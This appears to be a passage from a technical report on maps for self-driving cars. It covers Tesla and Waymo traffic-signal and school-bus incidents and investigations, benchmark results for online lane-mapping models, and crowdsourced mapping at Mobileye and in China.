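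The chance that the limit is 60 and the camera read it correctly is 0.025 × 0.95, or about 2.4 per cent. The chance that the limit is still 100 and the camera misread it is 0.95 × 0.01, or about 1 per cent. The probability that the camera is right is therefore about 71 per cent.

An exit ramp beside the motorway may have its own 60 sign. If, in another 3 per cent of cases, the camera reads that sign correctly but the software applies it to the motorway, the chance of an error rises from about 1 to 3.8 per cent, and the probability that the motorway's limit is 60 falls to 38 per cent. Better reading wouldn't help with this mistake, but a map that shows the ramp and its limit would.

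Always choosing the lower speed limit is sensible on a town street, but on a motorway it would make the car brake from 100 to 60 for no reason, with traffic close behind. A European driver can override a wrong limit by pressing the accelerator, but a driverless taxi has no driver to do this, so its software has to choose the right limit.

### Teslas at red lights

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that broke traffic laws, and red lights were one of its two main subjects. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 18 complaints and one media report of cars that didn't stop fully at a red light, didn't stay stopped, or showed the wrong signal on the screen. Tesla itself reported six more cases in which the car drove into the junction against a red light and crashed, and four of those crashes injured people.

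At least some of the cars had come to a complete stop at the red light before moving off, so they had evidently found the light. They then either misread its colour or responded to something that didn't apply to them, such as a green arrow for the next lane or the movement of the cars alongside. An HD map couldn't correct a misread colour, but it could help a car that was following the wrong light, because it would record which light controls which lane, as Google's did in 2011. NHTSA hasn't said which of these errors occurred.

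The investigation also covers cars that went straight on from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane meant for going straight. NHTSA found four Tesla reports, six complaints and one media report of these errors. An HD map stores the permitted movements for each lane, so a car with one could have checked its path even where the arrows were worn or hidden. Tesla's software gets some lane hints from its coarser map, but these didn't prevent the errors.

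Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to fix the problem there, but didn't say how. If Tesla changed how its cars handle that one junction, it stored knowledge about a particular place, much as it did with the list of junctions its Austin taxis were to avoid. If it retrained the network, other junctions with a similar layout should have improved too. Driving without high-definition maps can also have faults that keep recurring at one place.

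By December 2025 the number of reports had risen to 80, including 62 complaints from drivers, 14 reports from Tesla and four media accounts, according to EVMagz. NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) that it would assess whether the software can accurately detect signals, signs and lane markings and respond appropriately. It later gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to submit part of its answer. The investigation was still active in March 2026, according to CBT News, and NHTSA doesn't appear to have announced a result since.

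The 80 reports cover about 2.9 million cars, but they don't give a failure rate, because nobody has published how many red lights the cars handled correctly.

### Dark signals in San Francisco

Waymo's clearest trouble with traffic lights came on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut the power to roughly 30 per cent of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote worker to confirm what it has detected, and so many cars sent requests at once that the answers came late. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer and added to the congestion.

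The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports in *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The authority says that more than 1,500 cars stalled, but that seems to confuse cars with stoppages. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reports from a hearing in March 2026 that Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages, while a spokesperson said just over 800 cars had entered the area, so some cars must have stopped more than once.

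The map probably helped in finding the signals. At night, an unlit signal is a dark box on a dark pole, and a car without a map could drive through the junction without detecting it. If the map marks a signal at that spot, the car can identify a problem when it detects no light there.

The car may need to ask a person whether a signal is dark because its camera can also fail to see a working light. Suppose a signal is dark one time in 10,000 on an ordinary day, and glare or a dirty lens stops the camera from seeing a working light one time in 1,000. If the camera sees no light, the signal is really dark in only about 9 per cent of cases. In the other cases the light is working and may be red, so asking is reasonable. During a power cut that darkens 30 per cent of signals, the probability that a signal is dark when the camera sees no light rises to 99.8 per cent, and asking is almost pointless.

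Waymo began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. This information is also a prior, but it comes from current events and changes by the hour.

Waymo says the confirmation requests had worked in smaller power cuts. They failed in this one because the requests had a common cause and arrived together. One broken signal produces an occasional request, but a burnt-out substation produces hundreds within a few hours. If staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive, 300 cars will be waiting after an hour, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many cars each assistant looks after.

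Fortune (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, blamed the stoppages on operational management rather than the cars' software. That seems mostly right, but Waymo's engineers had designed the software to request help, and waiting for it in the middle of a junction is also a driving decision. The city also complained about communication. Its emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

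### A stop sign on a school bus

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. The sign can appear anywhere along the bus's route and stays out for about a minute, so no map can include it. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a bus unloading students, passing its extended crossing arm and stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month and judged that similar incidents had very probably happened before, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

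Waymo's recall that December covered 3,067 cars whose software sometimes made them move off too early after stopping for a school bus. According to Waymo, the cause was a feature meant to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, and some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way. The software ranked clearing the road above staying stopped, so they drove on. Police issued 12 citations for this between late September and mid-November, and nobody was hurt.

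Waymo had updated every car by 17 November, but its cars kept passing school buses. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin met a school bus coming the other way, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and was the first vehicle to stop. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal board that investigates transport accidents, the car then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

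This time the car's caution was right, and the person who was supposed to settle the doubt got the reading wrong. In terms of the stop-sign calculation, the software gave that one answer enough weight to override what its sensors had probably detected.

A map can help a little even with school buses. In Texas, oncoming drivers must stop for a school bus on an undivided road, such as the one in Austin, but not if the bus is on a separate roadway. A map can store which kind of road it is. It could also store where buses usually stop, so the car would have more reason to expect a stop arm there at eight in the morning, much as a map of traffic lights helps it anticipate signals.

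On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the 2025 update had fixed the school-bus problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update. Austin's school district has recorded 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Atlanta's schools have recorded six. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo says its cars have had no school-bus citations since March. That period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation.

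## Experiments on building the map while driving

Researchers at universities and carmakers publish scores for how well their models draw lanes from public driving recordings, and some have measured how much a stored map improves the results. Waymo and Tesla do not appear to publish such scores for their own software.

### From camera images to a list of points

These online mapping models usually cover an area 60 metres long and 30 metres wide, with the car in the middle. They draw three kinds of line in it: lane dividers, road boundaries such as kerbs, and the outlines of crosswalks.

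In the first stage, a neural network turns each patch of each camera image into features, which are lists of numbers like those Tesla's network uses.

The second stage, called lifting, moves the features onto a grid of the ground as seen from above. Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, divide lifting methods into pulling and pushing. A pulling method starts with a grid cell and calculates where it appears in the image. Suppose a level camera is 1.5 metres above the road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A cell 20 metres ahead and 2 metres to the left appears 1,000 × 2 ÷ 20 = 100 pixels left of the image's centre and 1,000 × 1.5 ÷ 20 = 75 pixels below the horizon, so the network takes features from around that spot. A pushing method starts with a pixel and estimates the distance to whatever it shows. If the network gives a 60 per cent chance to 20 metres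 and 40 per cent to 25, it adds the pixel's features to the cells at both distances in those proportions.

The third stage turns the grid into lines. It begins with a fixed number of empty slots, each with room for one line of 20 points. The network fills each slot with features from the relevant parts of the grid, then either gives it a type, 20 pairs of coordinates and a confidence score or marks it as unused. On a line 60 metres long, the points are about 3 metres apart. During training, a program matches the slots to the true lines in the way that gives the smallest total error, then adjusts the network to reduce that error. Most of these models output separate lines without showing which lane leads to which, whereas Tesla's 2022 network output lanes that were already connected.

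### How a drawn map gets its score

The usual score is mean average precision, from 0 to 100, which depends on how far each drawn line is from the true one. Researchers measure this as the Chamfer distance, the average gap between each point on one line and the nearest point on the other, taken in both directions. They then count which lines are right at thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres.

Suppose a street has four lane dividers, and a model draws four lines. Three are near real dividers, one is where there is no divider, and the model misses the fourth divider.

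| Line drawn | Confidence | Distance from a true divider | Right at 0.5 m | Right at 1 m | Right at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.3 m | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 80% | 0.7 m | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | 70% | No such divider | No | No | No |
| D | 60% | 1.2 m | No | No | Yes |

The scoring program goes down the list in order of confidence. At each correct line, it calculates the share of lines so far that are correct. It adds up these shares and divides by the number of true dividers. At 0.5 metres, only A is correct, which gives 1 ÷ 4, or 25 points. At 1 metre, A and B are correct, which gives (1 + 1) ÷ 4, or 50. At 1.5 metres, D is the third correct line out of four, which gives (1 + 1 + 0.75) ÷ 4, or 69. The three scores average 48. In a real test, the program pools the lines from thousands of images and averages the scores for the three kinds of line.

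Even the strictest threshold is loose for driving. Reid and colleagues allow a car a sideways error of 29 centimetres on a local street, so a drawn line can meet every threshold and still be too far off to steer by.

### Streets the models had already seen

Most of the experiments use one of two public datasets. nuScenes has 1,000 drives of 20 seconds each in Boston and Singapore, and Argoverse 2 has 1,000 drives of about 15 seconds each in six American cities. Their makers intended them mainly for detecting and tracking other road users, so they put each drive entirely in either the training set or the test set, which keeps the same passing vehicle out of both. But the same street can appear in both, because the cars drove repeatedly over small areas, about 5 square kilometres for nuScenes and 17 for Argoverse 2.

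Lilja and colleagues found that more than 80 per cent of the test images in nuScenes, and more than 40 per cent in Argoverse 2, were taken within 5 metres of where a training image was taken. A model could therefore do well by recognising the street from its buildings and signs and reproducing the lanes it had learned there. One model drew a road edge that was completely hidden from its cameras, and a lane divider on the far side of trucks and barriers.

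The researchers divided both collections again so that the training and test streets no longer overlapped, and retrained several models. Scores fell by an average of more than 35 points on nuScenes and by 12 on Argoverse 2. Adding lidar didn't prevent the fall. The table gives the results for MapTRv2, a widely used model from 2023.

| Collection | Test streets overlap training streets | New streets in the same cities | New cities |
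|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 72.7 | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| Argoverse 2 | 65.3 | 55.2 | 45.5 |

Lilja and colleagues also trained MapTRv2 on four times as many images from the same nuScenes drives. Its score rose by up to 24.9 points where the test streets overlapped the training streets, but by no more than 0.7 where they didn't, so the extra images taught the network almost nothing about other streets. They suggest that the denser images in Argoverse 2 helped models trained on it cope with new places, but its wider variety of streets seems more likely to be the main reason.

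*StreamMapNet* (2024) reported a 54 per cent overlap by area between the training and validation data in Argoverse 2. It proposed new splits of both Argoverse 2 and nuScenes, which many later researchers have adopted. Scores in the 60s and 70s on the old nuScenes split are now out of date. *D2HDMap* (Shon, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) compares its model, developed at Nissan, with earlier ones on the new nuScenes split. All of the models use only cameras and cover the usual area of 60 by 30 metres.

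| Model | Year | Stored map during the test | Score on new streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 2022 | None | 22.1 |
| MapTRv2 | 2023 | None | 29.9 |
| StreamMapNet | 2024 | None | 33.8 |
| MapDiffusion | 2025 | None | 35.6 |
| D2HDMap | 2026 | None | 37.8 |
| D2HDMap | 2026 | Centre line of each lane | 44.8 |

Results have improved steadily, but the best score without a map is still below the 48 in the four-line example, where the model missed one divider and predicted one that didn't exist.

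### Adding a navigation map

Three groups gave their models the road lines from OpenStreetMap. In *Augmenting Lane Perception and Topology Understanding with Standard Definition Navigation Maps* (2023), Luo, Weng and colleagues introduce SMERF, which represents each road as 11 points with a label such as "residential". The network uses these as it fills in the overhead grid. They tested SMERF on OpenLane-V2, a dataset that labels lane connections and traffic lights in Argoverse recordings.

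The score for detecting lane centre lines rose from 17.0 to 26.8 with one existing model, and from 28.2 to 33.4 with a stronger one called TopoNet. The scores for matching traffic lights and signs to the lanes they control rose less, from 20.6 to 23.4 with TopoNet. The gains were smaller on streets the models hadn't seen in training, where TopoNet's lane score rose only from 14.9 to 17.0. Luo and colleagues didn't test the models with an incorrect map.

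Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *P-MapNet*, tested longer distances on nuScenes, using the old division with its overlapping streets. Monninger, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NavMapFusion*, used the new division. Their model, developed at Mercedes-Benz, starts with randomly placed points and moves them into lines in a few steps, guided by the cameras and the map.

The table compares each model with a version that had no map. The scoring rules differ, and Monninger and colleagues used looser thresholds from 50 metres upwards, so scores are comparable only within a row.

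| Experiment | Distance ahead of the car | Without map | With navigation map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Up to 25 m | 20.4 | 22.4 |
| | 25 to 50 m | 16.3 | 26.3 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Up to 30 m | 27.7 | 30.7 |
| | Up to 60 m | 19.5 | 24.2 |
| | Up to 120 m | 11.4 | 16.4 |
| Monninger and colleagues | Up to 30 m | 35.6 | 35.6 |
| | Up to 40 m | 20.9 | 21.9 |
| | Up to 50 m | 22.4 | 26.6 |
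| | Up to 60 m | 11.8 | 18.0 |
| | Up to 75 m | 6.1 | 9.6 |

Close to the car, the cameras already show everything a navigation map could add. Further away, lanes shrink to a few pixels or disappear behind traffic, so it helps to know that the road bends left or meets another one. A score of 9.6 is 57 per cent higher than 6.1, but it still means that the model gets most distant lines wrong. At 50 km/h a car covers those 75 metres in five and a half seconds.

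Some of the improvement may not come from the map. In one comparison, Jiang and colleagues combined cameras with lidar and measured how much of the true map the drawn one overlapped. The score was 49.1 without a map as input and 60.2 with one. Adding a similar layer to the network without giving it a map raised the score to 53.4, so about 40 per cent of the gain came with the extra layer.

### A navigation map of the wrong place

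Monninger and colleagues tested faulty navigation maps most extensively. These tests all cover the 50 metres ahead of the car, where the model scored 22.4 without a navigation map and 26.6 with a correct one.

Small position errors in the map hardly affected the score. The researchers had aligned the map with the recordings by hand, but using it as downloaded lowered the score by only 0.6 points. A version of the model trained with random position errors of about a metre kept its score until the errors reached about 3 metres. Missing roads lowered the score more, but it fell below that of the mapless model only after more than 70 per cent of the roads were gone from the map.

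In the worst case, the map showed a different place, as if the car had lost track of where it was. The researchers also trained a version with the wrong map in one case out of ten.

| Training | Correct map | Map of another place |
|---|---|---|
| Always the correct map | 26.6 | 17.8 |
| One map in ten from elsewhere | 24.7 | 24.0 |

The second version copes with a wrong map mainly because it makes little use of any map. It scores only 0.7 points higher with a correct map than with a useless one.

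A model that trusts the map scores better on average unless the map is wrong more than about 23% of the time. Real maps are wrong far less often, since Lambert and Hays's test cars met a changed map square only about once in every 18,000 entries. A developer who tuned a model for the best average score would therefore make it trust the map heavily, and the rare junction where that trust causes a crash would barely affect the average.

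### Starting from a detailed map

In *Mind the map!*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to correct a flawed HD map of its surroundings using camera images. The model, MapEX, builds on MapTRv2. It puts each line of the old map into one of the slots that MapTRv2 would otherwise fill from scratch, then corrects the lines' positions. The network didn't always use the old map, even when it was perfectly accurate, so during training the researchers fixed in advance which slot belonged to which true line.

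The researchers made the flawed maps by editing the correct nuScenes maps. Some contained only the road boundaries. In others, they shifted each line by a random distance, typically about a metre, or moved every point by several metres. To imitate an old map, they deleted half the crosswalks and lane dividers, added some crosswalks that didn't exist, and bent the map slightly.

With the shifted lines, MapEX scored 84.8, compared with about 61 for MapTRv2 without a map. A rough calculation shows that MapEX did more than copy its input. If the sideways shifts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre, 38 per cent of lines stay within 0.5 metres of their true position, 68 per cent within 1 metre and 87 per cent within 1.5. A model that returned the flawed map unchanged, with equal confidence in every line, would score about 45 on long lines. Combining the map with the cameras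 gave a better result than either alone, although the test streets overlapped the training streets, so the network could have remembered some of the answers.

Lambert and Hays found that invented map changes are a weak substitute for real ones. *M3TR* (2024) argues that most invented changes don't fit what the sensors recorded. An outdated map shows a layout that the street once had, but random edits produce layouts that no engineer would have built.

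*RTMap* tested its model on recordings of streets with real changes, using a stored map built from the model's own earlier passes rather than a survey. On each drive, the model combined that map with its camera view, and a program outside the car then merged the new map into the stored one. The researchers added position errors, typically 0.75 metres sideways and 1.5 metres along the road, and covered an area 72 by 36 metres.

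| Type of road | Best model without a stored map | RTMap, second pass | RTMap, third pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (6 places) | 39.9 | 45.6 | 57.6 |
| Turning (9 places) | 28.0 | 45.5 | 55.4 |

This is a large gain from two earlier drives with ordinary cameras. Scores for lane dividers improved most, while those for kerbs rose by only about 8 points on straight roads. But fifteen places is a small sample, and the scores combine lines that had changed with the many that hadn't.

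Shon and colleagues trained three versions of a model with correct maps, then tested each with and without its map to measure how much performance it lost. D2HDMap itself uses only lane centre lines, which are not visible on the road but show where cars drive.

| Map used in training | Score with that map | Score after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Full HD map | 80.7 | 38.4 |
| Lane centre lines only | 44.8 | 37.8 |
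| Both | 87.6 | 39.1 |

The score of 80.7 is close to meaningless as a measure of detection, because the map already contained the lines that the model had to draw. Without the map, the model scored 42 points lower but still did slightly better than the best earlier models, so relying on the map doesn't seem to have stopped it from learning to detect lanes. This result covers only a missing map, and a model can respond very differently to a map that is wrong.

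Position errors were more damaging than with a navigation map. With a typical error of half a metre, D2HDMap's score fell from 44.8 to 38.8, only a point above its score with no map. It scored 36.0 with an error of 1 metre and 31.8 with 2 metres. Shon and colleagues had included position errors in the training, as Monninger's group did. Part of the loss occurred because a wrong position also misplaces the lines that D2HDMap stores from a moment earlier. Even so, the lane centre lines helped only when the car's position was accurate to well within a metre.

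### A golf cart with two cameras

*Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* took a model trained on nuScenes and ran it on a golf cart at the University of California, San Diego. The nuScenes cars have six cameras facing in all directions, while the cart had two facing forwards and a lidar with 16 beams. The model's design was meant to transfer between sensors. It first labels each part of the image as road, kerb or marking, then uses the lidar to place these labels on the ground, and draws the map's lines from the result.

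The model scored 48.8 on nuScenes, 14.8 on Argoverse 2 and 13.0 on the campus. Both the sensors and the streets were different on the campus, so this test can't separate their effects. In experiments by Lilja and colleagues, MapTRv2's score fell to about 21 when only the cities were new, which suggests that unfamiliar streets account for much of the drop.

Further training on 1,583 labelled campus images raised the campus score from 13.0 to 56.9. On roundabouts the score rose from 5.0 to 41.4, and on the one multi-lane road from 14.9 to 87.9. But the researchers had randomly split images of the same four areas, covering about 3.3 kilometres of road, into training and test sets, so the system was tested on streets it had been trained on. The multi-lane result comes from six test images. Part of the gain probably comes from memorising roads, which had also inflated scores on nuScenes.

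They also drove the cart through an area that they had kept out of training and testing. The model's map of a junction under construction included the narrowed upper arm, which the older satellite picture didn't show. The map was a mess in the lower part of the junction, where orange traffic posts blocked the view. The researchers judged the results by eye and didn't score them.

### From map scores to driving

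A better map score doesn't guarantee better driving. *MapTCL* (2026) points out that most models learn from each moment separately, so the lines they draw jitter from one image to the next. If a model draws a lane divider 40 centimetres too far left and, a tenth of a second later, 40 centimetres too far right, both drawings count as correct at every threshold. For a car steering by them, the lane would jump 80 centimetres.

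*Using Language and Road Manuals to Inform Map Reconstruction for Autonomous Driving* describes two 2024 studies by Gu, Song and colleagues that tested maps on a task closer to driving. The researchers used DenseTNT, which predicts where a vehicle will go in the next three seconds using a map and the vehicle's last two seconds of movement. They trained it once with the HD maps in nuScenes and again with maps drawn by online mapping models. With StreamMapNet's maps, the predictions were nearly as accurate as with the HD maps. With maps from a version of MapTRv2 that draws lane centre lines, they were better.

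Those results suggest that prediction doesn't need centimetre accuracy, but they don't show that it can do without a map. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a common prediction method became 10 per cent worse without an informative one. The three-second horizon also makes the task easier, because most vehicles keep doing what they were doing, and a metre's error in a lane line hardly affects the forecast for a car going straight. If the mapping model had trained on the streets it drew, its maps were also better than a car would get in a new town.

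The tests of Waymo's EMMA and of PriorEye, described earlier, score the car's path, with mixed results for HD maps. Tests on recorded drives, such as EMMA's, also do not show how errors build up. A model that steers 20 centimetres too far left each second loses a little accuracy in such a test, but on a road the car would be a metre out of place after five seconds.

A direct comparison would run the same car and software on the same streets with and without the map, and count how often a supervisor has to step in. If that happened once every 1,000 miles without the map, and the map prevented a fifth of those cases, reliably detecting the difference would take about 350,000 miles with the map and another 350,000 without it. Waymo's fleet was driving two million miles a week in late 2025, so it could cover that distance, although the company would have to put supervisors back behind the wheel.

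### What carries over to Waymo and Tesla

The scores are a poor guide to how Tesla's and Waymo's cars perform. All of nuScenes contains about five and a half hours of driving, while Tesla said in 2025 that its fleet could record 500 years of driving in a day. SMERF has about 40 million adjustable values, which is small for a neural network in 2026. A score of 38 on new streets therefore can't show that Tesla's cars misjudge lanes at anything like that rate. Camera-only tests also don't measure Waymo's live detection, which uses lidar to find kerbs directly.

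The difference between training on many streets and training on repeated images of the same streets is more likely to hold at a larger scale. Extra images of the same streets raised scores on those streets and almost nowhere else, while the collection with more streets produced models that performed better on new ones. Tesla's customers record many different streets and Waymo's taxis record the same streets repeatedly, so each company's recordings suit its own approach to maps.

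A network trained repeatedly on the same streets can also, in effect, store a map of them in its adjustable values, as the models that drew hidden kerbs did. If Tesla trained its network on recordings from its test drives in Austin, the network may have stored the layout of some of the city's junctions, although the car carries no HD map. People outside Tesla can't tell how much it has stored, and the company would have trouble finding out itself. Correcting one junction inside the network would also be harder than moving a stop line on a map.

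The tests with wrong positions help explain why each company's map suits its cars. A navigation map remained useful with position errors of about 3 metres, so Tesla's cars can use one without locating themselves precisely. It helps them most with distant lanes and junctions. The lane centre lines in D2HDMap lost most of their value when the position was wrong by half a metre. Cars that have satellite positioning but cannot match their surroundings to the map would therefore gain little from Waymo's kind of map, but Waymo's cars locate themselves precisely enough to use the detail.

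## Other carmakers: shared maps at Mobileye and fewer maps in China

Like Tesla, other carmakers needed software that works for private owners on any road. Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies camera chips and driver-assistance software to more than 50 carmakers, stores lanes in a map that its customers' cars build as they drive. Chinese carmakers, including Huawei's partners, launched city driving features that relied on HD maps and began to drop the maps in 2023.

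### Ten kilobytes per kilometre

Mobileye announced its shared-map scheme in 2015, and cars from BMW, Nissan and Volkswagen began sending data in 2018, according to Mobileye's *CES 2021* (2021), a live blog of a talk by its chief executive, Amnon Shashua. The camera's chip finds lane markings, kerbs, signs and poles and converts them into coordinates. The car uploads these coordinates rather than pictures, sending about 10 kilobytes per kilometre, or a megabyte an hour at 100 km/h.

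Mobileye's *The Why and How of Making HD Maps for Automated Vehicles* (2019) describes two filters on these uploads. The car discards everything within a random distance of the trip's start and end, so the data doesn't show exactly where the driver set off or parked. Before uploading the rest, the car reports which road it drove, and Mobileye's server accepts or refuses the data depending on how much it has recently received from that road. The server compares the accepted data with the stored map and updates the map where they differ.

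The finished map is small too. According to Mobileye's *REM™ Gives Our Autonomous Vehicles the HD Maps They Need* (2021), its map of 25,000 kilometres of Japanese road takes up 400 megabytes. That is about 26 kilobytes per mile, or roughly a 400th of the lane and road layer in the 2020 format described at the start. But because the server receives only coordinates, it can't go back to the picture if the chip missed a kerb.

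Shashua thinks lane shapes are the easier part of mapping. He listed five other things the map has to hold: the paths cars can take, which lane has priority, which lights and crosswalks belong to which lane, where to stop or give way, and how fast people usually drive. Survey cars record none of these directly, but they can be inferred from how ordinary people drive. If cars in the left lane set off whenever a particular light turns green, that light probably controls the left lane. The method also picks up bad habits, such as a usual speed above the legal limit.

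### From scattered drives to one lane line

Mobileye doesn't appear to have published a detailed account of how it merges drives. Immel, Fehler and colleagues (2023), in *HD Map Generation from Noisy Multi-Route Vehicle Fleet Data on Highways*, describe a method for doing this, developed with Mercedes-Benz. They used 134 stretches of driving on a motorway near Stuttgart, recorded by production cars with ordinary satellite positioning.

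The program picks one drive at random as a rough guide to the road's course. Every two metres or so along it, the program draws a line across the road and notes where this line crosses the markings that each car detected. The crossings are smeared out, because every car's estimated position was wrong by a different amount. The program sorts them into groups, one for each supposed lane line, and looks for a single sideways correction for each drive that makes the groups as tight as possible:

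$$\min_{o}\ \sum_i \mathrm{Var}\big(c_i(o)\big)+\sum_i e^{-s\,d_i^2}$$

Here $o$ is the list of corrections, $c_i(o)$ is group $i$ after applying them, $d_i$ is the distance from that group to the nearest group of the same type, and $s$ is a constant chosen to suit the expected lane width. The first sum is small when the drives line up. The second grows when two groups come close together, which stops the program from lining up the drives by merging two neighbouring lane lines into one. The program then sorts the crossings again with the new corrections and repeats, because the groups and the corrections depend on each other.

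One correction per drive works because most of the error comes from the car's estimated position, which shifts all its lane lines together. Suppose a lane's lines are actually at 0 and 3.6 metres. Four cars pass, and the fourth fails to detect the left line.

| Drive | Position error | Left line, as reported | Right line, as reported | Left, corrected | Right, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
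| A | +1.0 | 1.0 | 4.7 | 0.05 | 3.75 |
| B | −0.8 | −0.8 | 2.7 | 0.15 | 3.65 |
| C | +0.4 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.10 | 3.70 |
| D | −0.2 | Missed | 3.4 | – | 3.70 |
| Average | +0.1 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 0.10 | 3.70 |

Plain averaging gives a lane 3.5 metres wide, 10 centimetres too narrow, because the drive that missed the left line still shifts the average position of the right one. After the corrections the width is correct, but the whole lane is 10 centimetres out of place. The lane lines don't show which car's position was correct, so the method can only keep the middle of the road roughly where the uncorrected drives put it.

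Immel and colleagues then replace each group with the point where its detections are densest, and join these points from one step to the next. At an exit, where a lane line splits, the program connects the leftover point to its nearest neighbour. The resulting lines were on average less than half a metre from lines people had traced on satellite pictures, and the error was lower where more cars had driven.

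Repeated drives improve a map only up to a point. *An End-to-End System for Crowdsourced 3d Maps for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) compared the positions of traffic signs mapped by ordinary cars in San Diego with those of 31 surveyed signs. The error levelled off at 17 centimetres after 25 journeys, probably because some errors are the same on every drive.

Averaging positions also doesn't correct a sign that the camera has misread, such as a stop sign mistaken for a give-way sign, as Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet (2026) point out in *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping*. Working with Renault, they simulated fleets of 5 to 50 cars because the effect of fleet size on map quality is still poorly understood. In their design, when a car reports a change, the server requests data from every car entering the area until the map there is good enough.

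How long that takes depends on traffic. If 25 passes are enough, a new map takes less than half an hour on a motorway with one contributing car a minute, and nearly two weeks on a country road with two such cars a day.

### Right next to the car, wrong on the globe

The 10-centimetre shift in the example is an error in absolute accuracy, which is how correctly a map places things on Earth. Relative accuracy is how correctly it places them in relation to other things nearby, which affects whether a lane has the right width, for example. *B²F-Map* measured both, using production cars that upload lane lines as compact curves, along with signs and the cars' own estimated positions. It merged eight drives in each of two European areas and compared the result with professionally surveyed maps.

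| Average error of the lane lines | Area 1 | Area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 59 cm | 76 cm |
| Relative | 12 cm | 8 cm |

The offset cancels out for a car that locates itself by the signs and lines on the map, as with Aurora's maps. Mobileye built its scheme around this. Its *HD Maps vs AV Maps* (2021) argues that a car needs accuracy only within about 200 metres of itself, and gives a figure of 10 centimetres for locating the car on the map. If a map stretched a 10-kilometre road by a tenth of a per cent, the far end would be 10 metres out of place, but the 200 metres ahead of the car would be only 20 centimetres too long.

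The map's offset stops cancelling out when the car adds information from other sources given in true coordinates. If the map were 76 centimetres off, a precise satellite fix would be misplaced on it by that distance, and a closure along one lane edge, taken from a city's list, would appear in the wrong lane.

The relative error averages 8 to 12 centimetres, but adding two standard deviations gives 20 centimetres in Area 2 and 33 in Area 1. Under the Ford calculation, the error has to stay within 20 centimetres on freeways and 10 on local streets 95 per cent of the time. So a car with a map like this still has to use its cameras to stay in its lane, and the map mostly adds what the cameras can't see yet. Mobileye's maps may be more accurate because they draw on hundreds or thousands of drives, but the company doesn't appear to have published a comparable test.

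### Mobileye's coverage in 2026

Over eight million cars sent Mobileye data on 34.5 billion miles of driving in 2025, according to Mobileye's annual report. Mobileye estimates that its data covers more than 95 per cent of the motorways, trunk roads and primary roads in the United States, and the same share in Europe. Each region has about 0.8 million miles of these roads. For other types of road, Mobileye claims only "a large majority" in the annual report. In a July press release, Mobileye (2026) claimed to cover more than 95 per cent of public roads. Main roads make up only about a fifth of the public network in the United States, so the press release's claim covers far more road, and the annual report's claim is safer to rely on.

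Mobileye gets plenty of data from main roads. If half of the 34.5 billion miles were on those 1.6 million miles of road, cars sent data from an average spot about 30 times a day. In January 2021 Shashua predicted a billion kilometres a day by 2024, but the 2025 figure works out to about 150 million. He also said then that Mobileye updated its maps monthly and aimed to cut that to minutes. The company now calls the updates continuous but doesn't say how long one takes.

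Most cars that use this map need a driver to watch the road. One product combines the map with a single front camera and can, for example, keep a car in its lane on an unmarked road by following the path that earlier drivers took. Tesla tried the same idea in 2015. The carmaker Stellantis plans to add Mobileye's version to some American models in 2027. A more advanced system with 11 cameras changes lanes and turns at junctions under supervision, and Mobileye had delivered more than 350,000 of these systems by the end of 2025. Its driverless system, which will use the same maps, is still in development and testing. Mobileye and Volkswagen are preparing for 100,000 autonomous vehicles by 2033, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Mobileye, VW Gearing Up for 100,000 AVs by 2033*.

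### How Chinese carmakers gave up HD maps

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, supplies driving systems to carmakers, including the maker of Aito cars. Its first city-driving system needed HD maps and reached only a few big cities. In March 2023 Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's car business, explained why the next version wouldn't depend on HD maps. 42HOW's *Huawei's ADS 2.0 to be featured in Wanjie M5* (2023) quotes him complaining that the maps were expensive, their updates were too slow, and collecting data for the whole country was very difficult. He said even a small road in Shanghai took a long time to deal with, and that China's roads change every day.

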